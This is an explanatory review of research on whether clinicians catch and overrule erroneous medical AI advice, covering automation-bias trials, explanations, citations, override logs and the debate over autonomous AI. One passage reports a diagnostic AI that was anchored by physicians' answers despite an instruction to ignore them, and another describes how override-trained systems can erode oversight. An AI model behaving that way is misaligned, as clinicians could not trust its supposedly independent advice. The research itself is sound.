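Simulated clinicians are a poor substitute for real ones. Cenacchi and colleagues built simulated psychologists that accepted, changed or deferred an AI's ratings of depression and trauma. Across 480,000 simulated decisions, adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23 percent. But the program turns an override into an acceptance if the override's probability falls below a set level of "friction", so more friction can only increase acceptance. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a real psychologist would respond. The simulation is more useful for finding broken buttons and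 faulty logs before clinicians use the system.

### A small supervised launch

The next step is to let a few clinicians use the tool for real decisions, for example on one ward where a senior doctor reviews each case the same day. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare this stage to the early phases of drug testing, which come before large trials. They wrote the guideline, known as DECIDE-AI, with the help of 151 experts from 18 countries.

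DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting studies, so it doesn't prescribe a study design, and a tool can't pass or fail it. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. They cover whether the tool seems useful on a small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need. Researchers who follow the checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, describe the intended users, the tool's place in the patient's care and its expected effect on patients.

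A small launch can reveal that doctors misread a percentage or that alerts arrive after the ward round, but it can't rule out uncommon harm. If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Li and Wang argue that researchers should compare the existing pathway with the same pathway plus AI, including what clinicians do next. A study that measures only whether the software was right could miss cases where a doctor ignored it, or followed it and operated unnecessarily.

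### Auditing the logs

Once a tool is in routine use, the hospital can audit its logs. Suppose two teams use the same software on 1,000 similar cases each. The software is right in 900 of each team's cases, and each team overrides it 70 times. The example assumes, for simplicity, that a clinician who rightly rejects the advice always reaches the correct answer.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
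| Overrides | 70 | 70 |
| Right overrides | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong overrides | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong acceptances | 60 | 90 |
| Correct final decisions | 910 (91%) | 850 (85%) |

The number of correct decisions is the software's 900, plus the right overrides, minus the wrong ones. Team A makes slightly more correct decisions than the software alone, and Team B makes fewer. Team B's choice of cases was not much better than chance, since 70 random overrides would have included seven of the software's errors on average. Both teams override 7 percent of decisions, so the override rate alone can't show whether oversight works.

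In this example, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. By that test, the sampled overrides of drug-interaction alerts did more good than harm, and those of kidney alerts did the opposite. But the test assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. If Team B's ten right overrides had each saved a life and its 60 wrong ones had each led to an extra blood test, few people would want the team to stop overriding.

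Clinicians who reject a wrong answer also need to find the right one. This is automatic with a yes-or-no question, but when there are twenty possible diagnoses they may replace one mistake with another. If that happened in ten of Team A's 40 right overrides, the team's accuracy would be 90 percent, no better than the software's.

To explain these results, the log must record the clinician's first judgement, the software's advice and the final decision. Of Team A's 60 wrong acceptances, perhaps 45 came from doctors who had already reached the same wrong answer, and 15 from doctors who gave up a correct one. In that case, the advice introduced only 15 of the mistakes. Telling staff to trust the AI less would do little about the other 45, which would require better doctors or better software. SimClinician's log stores the advice, the action, the final rating and the time, but not the first judgement,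 so it could not separate the two groups.

Recording a first judgement in every case takes time, so a hospital might do it only for a sample. The hospital also needs a reliable way to establish the right answer, such as a later test result or a panel of experts who don't know what the software advised. If it can't review every case, it can start with the overrides, which are enough to calculate how much a team raises or lowers the software's accuracy. To find the mistakes that clinicians accepted, it also needs to review cases where they agreed with the software. In Team B's log, a random sample of 100 acceptances would contain about ten errors.

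### Training AI on overrides

Singh and colleagues propose using overrides to improve the software. Developers already train language models on people's choices between two answers, and an override similarly shows that a clinician preferred one action to another. Overrides also have the advantage that an expert makes the choice and the hospital may later see what happened to the patient. An edited recommendation can be even more useful because it shows how the advice should have been different.

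Their main example is starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about a quarter. They divide the reasons for overriding into five groups, each of which calls for a different response:

| Reason | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says he hasn't been taking his medicine | The information the model uses |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The model's ranking of treatments |
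| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit | Nothing in the model |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The model's information about local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug before | The support that the clinician gets |

Clinicians rarely say which group an override belongs to, so the software has to infer it from their past decisions, what they did instead and how their colleagues responded. The last group of overrides matters most to the proposal. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject a drug because they lack the confidence to start it. A model that counted every response equally would treat those rejections as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". The kidney alerts show that the danger is realistic. Doctors dismissed most of them, and the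 reviewers judged that most of those dismissals were wrong, so a model trained on those decisions could learn to drop a useful warning.

To prevent this, the proposed system gives each clinician a capability score, κ, between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The weight of her response is β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ, where β₀ and β₁ are positive constants. Even a clinician with a score of 0 has some influence, and her influence increases with her score.

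Suppose the 35 less skilled clinicians who override the recommendation each have a weight of 0.3, and the 15 who accept it each have a weight of 1. The overrides then add up to 10.5 and the acceptances to 15, so the model keeps recommending the drug. If the less skilled clinicians each had a weight of 0.75, the overrides would outweigh the acceptances by about 26 to 15. The method therefore works only if the weights differ enough and the capability scores are accurate.

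The system estimates those scores by alternating between two steps. First, it checks how well its current model of good treatment predicts each clinician's decisions, and gives higher scores to the clinicians it predicts well. It then updates the model, giving more weight to clinicians with high scores. The problem is that a doctor who is right where the model is wrong will look less capable, and the model will learn less from her. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and address it by testing the finished model against patients' outcomes, rejecting it if the actions it prefers go with worse results. That comparison also requires careful statistical work, because sicker patients may get different treatment.

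They concede several other failures:

- Skilled clinicians may share a bad habit, which the weighting would amplify.
- A clinician who accepts 95 percent of recommendations without thinking looks as if she agrees with them, especially before any outcomes are known.
- If the model wrongly stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or reject it, so the data that would correct the mistake never arrive.
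- Some outcomes are missing because patients change insurer, go to another hospital or get worse in ways that records don't capture.
- If clinicians treat minority patients differently without a medical reason, the model may learn to do the same.

The third failure is particularly hard to spot, because override rates would be low and the system would appear to work well. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally testing recommendations that the model now ranks low and keeping track of what it has stopped recommending. For the last problem, they say developers need to add a fairness constraint before using the method on a large scale.

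The proposal grew out of work on a single platform, and its numbers are illustrative. Singh and colleagues say validation is under way but report no results. They also want supervisors to see a dashboard of clinicians' capability in each area. The dashboard could help a hospital decide who needs training. It could also discourage the honest disagreement the system is supposed to learn from, if a nurse practitioner knows that rejecting the software's advice may lower her score.

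## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

A clinician can reject bad advice only if she realises it is bad. In experiments, many of which used planted errors, doctors missed a large share of the mistakes. How many they missed depended on the task, their own expertise and what else the screen showed them.

### Early experiments with images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps determine a patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

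| Experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. That group had only five people, with an average of more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study. The experiment compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggested categories that were too high, which would tend to cause unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

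Another 2023 study, by Jabbour and colleagues, did measure how clinicians performed without AI. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

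Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. With these, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did reveal the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the University of Michigan. But a clinician still had to recognise what the highlighted area meant and conclude that the prediction was worthless, which is difficult to do while also diagnosing the patient.

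Clinicians were about 14 points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice in Jabbour's study, and 37 to 60 points more accurate in Dratsch's. The tasks were very different, so there is no single rate at which clinicians follow bad advice.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can support a wrong diagnosis with a full argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians, all trained to use AI, worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult the model's recommendations. One group received error-free recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the other group's cases, and that group's diagnoses were less accurate than the first group's.

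In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that this effect comes from wrong information of any kind, not from automation. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's confident guess can also mislead doctors. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed AI advice only with error-free AI advice. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a third group that receives the same flawed text, attributed to a colleague.

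The objection seems right about what the trial can prove. It doesn't help a patient who has been misdiagnosed, but it matters for prevention. A warning about automation bias could help if doctors trust a statement more because a computer produced it. But if they are responding to a plausible but false argument, they need better advice or an independent way to check the advice they get.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether clinicians notice AI errors. The study tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages it used from guidelines or textbooks. Each of 46 physicians from 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their mind. CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight. The researchers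 didn't plant any of these errors, and the invitation did not mention that some answers would be wrong.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, though some of the increase could come from having a second look at the question. The most informative cases are those where either the physician or the software started out right and the other was wrong:

| | CORA right, physician wrong at first | CORA wrong, physician right at first |
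|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 171 | 48 |
| Physician switched to CORA's answer | 110 (64%) | – |
| Physician gave up the correct answer | – | 17 (35%) |
| Physician made the wrong final choice | 61 | 17 |

These physicians could partly tell good advice from bad, since they changed their answers much more often when CORA was right. Chanda and colleagues point out that people who simply deferred to the software would have given up nearly all their correct answers. The physicians also wrongly overrode CORA 61 times but wrongly accepted its advice only 17 times. Training them to be more sceptical might therefore make their decisions worse, unless the scepticism applied mainly to CORA's mistakes.

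### Do explanations and citations help?

The FDA's exemption for some decision support requires that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Jabbour's study suggests that showing the basis may not be enough, and later experiments show that doing so can make wrong advice more convincing.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. In one experiment, 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The AI's answer was wrong for two of the 12. The table shows how many percentage points the participants' accuracy changed by after they saw the AI's answer.

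| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the model's confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the areas that influenced the model | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They applied a real criterion to an ambiguous feature more often than they described a feature that wasn't in the photograph, which was rare. For example, one explanation gave the mismatched halves of a harmless but irregular mole as evidence of melanoma. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

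The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on accuracy, with or without an explanation. MIT IMES concludes that clinicians "were not tripped up". Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, more cautiously describes an effect that fades sharply but not completely with clinical training.

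The cautious version is easier to defend. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time. If they did about as well on the photographs where the AI was wrong, following every mistake could lower their accuracy on those photographs by only 11 or 12 points, because they would have got most of them wrong anyway. The members of the public started at about 70 percent, so their accuracy could fall much further. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise helps. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

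With the written explanations, physicians did at least have a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which of her answers are doubtful can ask for a second opinion or order another test, even if the explanation hasn't improved her diagnosis.

Chanda and colleagues found a similar problem with citations. Before giving a final answer, the physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When they had first been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 77 percent of cases if they thought at least one passage supported it, compared with 34 percent if they thought none did. But when they had first been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a passage supported CORA's answer, compared with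 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

A citation can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is right, so a doctor who checks only whether the source is relevant will find it reassuring. Relying on the citations still worked well on average. When most of the physicians rating a question thought a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent when they saw no support. But relying on the citations failed in some of the cases where the physicians most needed a warning.

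These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. The physicians also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so physicians whom the answer had already persuaded may have read the passages more generously. Measuring how much the citations changed doctors' minds would take an experiment that varied citation quality.

### Who should go first?

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* suggests this remedy, based on the dermatology study.

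In the dermatology study, seeing the AI first made no significant difference to final accuracy for the public or for physicians, but it did seem to make people more deferential. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share whom the researchers classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first.

The measure is crude, however. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong, so someone who ignored the AI and made a different mistake would also count. Physicians are right 11.5 percent of the time on this task, and the AI is wrong about two or three times in 12, so roughly three-quarters of physicians would count as deferential even if they never looked at its answer. The finding that deferential people had lower accuracy to begin with may be true, but it partly follows from how deference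 was measured, because less skilled people are more likely to get those cases wrong for any reason.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared having the AI diagnose first with having the physician diagnose first, using a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to work with clinicians. Seventy US physicians had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses first. In the other, the physician answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google or medical databases, and then received the AI's second opinion. The system could also combine the two assessments in a table that showed where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

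Physicians scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent using ordinary resources alone. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient's care.

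This is consistent with the worry about anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. The AI's advice was usually good, so physicians who anchored on it would usually benefit. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the advice is bad. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reviews earlier research and likewise notes that early suggestions improved diagnoses and late ones barely did. A doctor who has already made up her mind may resist wrong advice but also be slow to accept correct advice.

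When physicians entered their own diagnoses first, those diagnoses also influenced the AI's second opinion, even though the researchers had instructed the model to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48 percent of the time when the physician went first, and 3 percent of the time when the AI did. A doctor could easily mistake this overlap for independent confirmation. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's diagnoses, and hiding the result until the doctor has entered them.

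The joint table is harder to judge because the trial had no group that used the same model without it, and the system failed to display it in 10 percent of second-opinion cases. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 second-opinion cases but fell in 12 (8 percent). Nearly all participants said the tool had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, so confidence would not have helped much to identify those 12.

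Some errors were easy to catch. One physician noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), and the model corrected itself when told. She could check that mistake against one number in the case, but a wrong diagnosis that fits most of the facts is harder to spot.

### Traffic lights and training

Another remedy is to tell doctors which advice deserves more scrutiny. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians trained in AI. Everyone worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted, clinically significant errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two "nudges", prompts meant to change behaviour without removing any choices:

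- a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to give the physicians realistic expectations
- an accuracy rating for the recommendation in each case, with a coloured traffic light, based on the average from three language models of different families.

The group that received the nudges scored 7.6 points higher. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. Because the physicians received both nudges together, the trial doesn't show which one helped.

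The traffic light encourages doctors to think, but part of its benefit probably comes from giving them a second opinion, since a red light means that three other models flagged the advice as doubtful. This only helps when the other models detect the error. They may detect a mistake that a researcher has planted in an otherwise good answer more easily than one that several models make for the same reason, such as an outdated guideline in their training data. A green light on a shared mistake could make a doctor more confident in the wrong advice.

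A better test would report results for flawed and sound cases separately. A traffic light that only made physicians reject more advice could raise their scores in a test where half the cases contain errors, but lower them in a hospital where few cases do.

Both trials by Qazi and colleagues recruited only physicians who already had some AI training. The nudge trial required at least ten hours of instruction in using a language model, including hands-on practice, according to its registry entry as reproduced by ClinicalTrialsFinder. The earlier trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the problem.

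There is more evidence that medical expertise helps clinicians resist wrong AI advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted it better than junior colleagues, and primary care physicians relied on AI less than medical students did. But these comparisons were not randomised. Years of experience also made no significant difference to overall performance in Everett and colleagues' trial, though the trial did not measure how people responded to errors.

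RSNA reports other suggestions from Dratsch, including displaying the system's confidence in each answer and making sure users feel accountable for their decisions. Displaying confidence could help with borderline cases, but not with errors the system makes with high confidence. Making doctors feel more accountable could backfire if they expect more blame for rejecting the software than for following it.

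### When errors are rare

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a good clinical tool, from about one case in eight with CORA to half the cases in the trials by Qazi and colleagues. Sánchez warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated and 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong.

Errors do less total damage if they are rare. In Jabbour's study, clinicians' accuracy rose 2.9 points with standard predictions and fell 11.3 points with biased ones. If those effects stayed the same, a tool would lower average accuracy once more than about 20 percent of its predictions were biased, since 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) is about 0.20. At 2 percent, it would still raise average accuracy by about 2.6 points. In the melanoma task given to the public, persuasive written explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong,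 but they still gave the best overall result with two errors in 12. Their advantage would be larger with fewer errors.

But the effects would probably change, since people have less reason to check a tool they rarely see fail. The experiments may therefore overestimate the total harm from a reliable tool and still underestimate how often a clinician would miss one of its rare errors.

Clinicians also find it harder to override the software correctly when its mistakes are rare. Looking for those mistakes is like using a risk score to find a rare disease. Suppose a clinician catches 80 percent of wrong recommendations and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of correct ones. The table shows what would happen over 10,000 cases with two invented tools.

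| | Tool wrong in 20% of cases | Tool wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2,000 | 100 |
| Right overrides | 1,600 | 80 |
| Correct recommendations | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrong overrides | 400 | 495 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 80% | 14% |

The clinician is equally skilled in both columns. With the weaker tool, her overrides prevent many more mistakes than they cause, but with the better one, about six of every seven overrides are wrong. For her overrides of the better tool to prevent as many mistakes as they cause, she could reject no more than about 0.8 percent of its correct recommendations. At her current rate, overriding would help patients overall only if her right overrides mattered much more to them than her wrong ones.

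A tool with a low average error rate can still often be wrong for one group of patients. If it makes nearly all its mistakes in patients over 80, it will be wrong much more often on a geriatric ward than in a student clinic. A doctor on the geriatric ward would have good reason to override it more often, provided somebody had told her about the problem or she had seen enough errors to notice it.

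### From written cases to live care

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short written cases that already contain the important facts. In practice, a doctor has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. She may catch a wrong suggestion because the patient mentions something that isn't in the record, or she may accept it early and never ask the question that would have shown it was wrong.

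Vignettes also leave out the interruptions, the waiting patients and the consequences of being wrong. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, longer than many doctors could spend checking a computer's suggestion. But participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are careless. In real care, clinicians can often correct a mistake later, as when Ruth's culture results come back, but a vignette usually ends with the first decision.

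In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the software made suggestions during a simulated conversation, while the physician was still gathering information. This is a little closer to practice than a written case. The study also found a sign of over-reliance, so the problem is probably not limited to written cases.

There is little evidence from real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in live care, where some physicians received input from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which of them had received this input, and did hardly better than chance. They regard this as strong evidence that physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what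 the physicians would have written anyway. Testing whether physicians noticed the chatbot's mistakes would require a separate analysis of the cases where it was wrong.

A more direct example comes from software that has long printed suggested interpretations on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of recordings that the software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians caught most of the errors, but they accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

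## Do patients do better when clinicians can overrule the AI?

In the experiments described so far, clinicians accepted some of the AI's bad advice and rejected some of its good advice. Letting them overrule the AI helps patients only if it prevents more harm than it causes. To test this, researchers would have to compare clinicians using AI with AI working alone. Most trials with real patients instead compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't, which tests the effect of giving clinicians AI rather than the effect of letting them overrule it.

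### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people, AI and the two together performed on many kinds of task.

The preprint distinguishes between augmentation, where people do better with AI than without it, and synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone. On average it found no synergy, so a hospital that wanted only accuracy would have done better to use either the people or the AI, whichever was stronger.

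In a trial, 50 physicians worked through cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians did slightly better with GPT-4 than without it, but GPT-4 alone did better than physicians using it.

The average also covers two opposite effects, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians. Working together improved the results when people were better at the task than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. This is roughly what one would expect, since a very accurate tool leaves people few errors to correct.

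However, the experiments may underestimate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses all 74 studies in the meta-analysis and finds that most lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. It finds tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies that gave this feedback. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with positive synergy when participants also got feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. Other differences between the studies could explain these patterns. Still, a doctor who uses the same tool for years could in principle learn when it tends to be wrong, which a volunteer in a short experiment can't.

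### The argument for AI alone

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They disagree with the common view that the best care will come from physicians using AI. Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a page that reproduces the essay's opening, lists five tasks at which they believe language models already rival or outperform physicians:

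- getting the relevant information from the patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases.

They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose skills by relying on it. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who steps in to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as Medical Economics quotes them. They predict that superior autonomous AI will be ready for some, and maybe many, medical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

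The evidence that AI can outperform physicians in tests is fairly strong. epocrates reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 percent of the subset they worked through. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's AMIE system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for primary care physicians.

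But these results don't show that adding a physician makes the AI's results worse. Emanuel and colleagues base that claim on the meta-analysis, the GPT-4 trial and research on algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to take advice from a computer. This aversion appeared in 75 percent of studies of algorithmic advice and was strongest among experts.

A study of treatment plans for complex lung cancer supports the same conclusion. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians to write plans and scored them from 0 to 100 by how fully they met requirements set by a panel of specialists. The physicians averaged 53 points without help and 66 with a language-model system. The system's own plans were shorter but scored 19 points higher than those of physicians using it. However, the score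 rewards a plan for mentioning everything relevant, so physicians may have lost points for leaving out what seemed obvious to them. Several of the researchers work for a medical technology company.

The best evidence for the essay's position comes from a study of 461 real visits, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler describe in a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). The software questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians with access to that advice then saw the patients and made their own recommendations, which were worse than the software's. The AI had to gather the facts itself rather than work from a prepared written case. But some of the gap may come from physicians who never read the advice. And the study compared the quality of the recommendations, which may not match how the patients fared.

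Most of the other evidence comes from written cases and simulations that tested models since replaced. Emanuel and colleagues discount a less favourable meta-analysis because 80 of its 83 studies tested older versions of ChatGPT, yet they rely on the trial of GPT-4, which is also an older model. They have some reason to treat the two differently, because if an older model could beat physicians, a newer one probably can too, but an older model's failure is only weak evidence that a newer one would fail.

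The score of the physicians who used GPT-4 could be just as outdated, though. They gained only 2 points from it, while physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues gained 7 to 10 points from a version instructed to work with clinicians. The two trials used different cases, but the larger gain suggests that how a hospital combines doctors and AI affects how much the doctors improve.

Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest in autonomous care. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and another author has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at a growth equity firm that invests in health care. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit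 from what they recommend. That doesn't remove the concern, but he is right that a conflict of interest doesn't make the argument wrong. The conflict is a good reason for people with no stake in the result to repeat the key comparisons.

### What the critics dispute

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, insists that physicians must stay in the loop. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. This doesn't really answer the essay, which is about thinking tasks, not the physical work of emergency care. His objections to the evidence are stronger. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he points out that many of the studies are unblinded simulations and that not all of them support the thesis.

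The critics' most practical objection is that AI may not get the right facts from patients. Robert Wachter, head of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when given well-chosen facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. But patients often don't know which details matter. He cites an Oxford study in which a language model diagnosed much less accurately when lay people described the case to it than when it received the written case.

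Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the lay people in that study were describing somebody else's illness. If the case description mentioned the worst headache of the patient's life, a participant might tell the model only about a bad headache. They also cite a comparison in which expert physicians rated AMIE's questioning about patients' complaints favourably in 97 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for physicians' questioning. Those patients were actors, and an actor with a script may give clearer answers than someone who is ill and frightened, so the 461 real visits are more convincing on this point.

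Wachter also compares doctors to doormen. Automatic doors did not eliminate doormen, because doormen also took in parcels and listened to residents' complaints. Doctors likewise do more than diagnose, and patients may go on valuing that other work. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a less accurate doctor in charge, unlike keeping a doorman, might kill people.

The analogy supports keeping doctors, but it is a weaker reason to let them overrule the AI. A doctor could explain a bad prognosis and help a patient choose between treatments without being able to change the diagnosis. Prasad even suggests that an oncology nurse with a good bedside manner could do much of the comforting. An argument for letting doctors overrule the AI therefore has to show that they improve some decisions.

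### What NHS readers overruled

In breast screening, researchers can count how often clinicians wrongly overrule the AI, because they can find out later which women had cancer. Two Google employees report in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) that human readers overruled the company's AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended recalling a woman for more tests. The finding comes from *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), which tested the software on old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. The study did not affect anyone's care, according to its registration, *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (ISRCTN, 2022).

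In the NHS, two people normally read each mammogram. One of the study's two centres sent a case to arbitration, a further review that makes the final decision, when the readers disagreed. The other sent every case in which at least one reader wanted to recall the patient. The researchers replaced the second reader with the AI and applied the same rules. Twenty-two qualified readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases, including those from a comparison group with two human readers. In cases the AI had read, they could see the areas it had marked.

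The table shows the results before arbitration, counting a recall by either reader, and after it.

| | Two human readers, before | Two human readers, after | One reader and AI, before | One reader and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled, of 352 cancers found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Recalled, of 136 cancers that appeared between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
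| Recalled, of 235 cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer who were not recalled | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

With AI as the second reader, the first stage picked up more than twice as many of the later cancers. Arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage, but also most of the false alarms, so the final results were about as good as with two human readers. The AI saved an estimated 36 to 44 percent of reading time, even though more cases needed arbitration.

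Of the 93 women with cancer whose recall the pairs overruled, 13 had a cancer that the original screening found, 28 had one that appeared before the next screening, and 52 had one that the next screening found. Arbitration also stopped 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for each woman with cancer whose recall it overruled. Xi and Golden mention that arbitration filtered out many false alarms but don't give the number, which makes the 93 overruled recalls look worse than they were.

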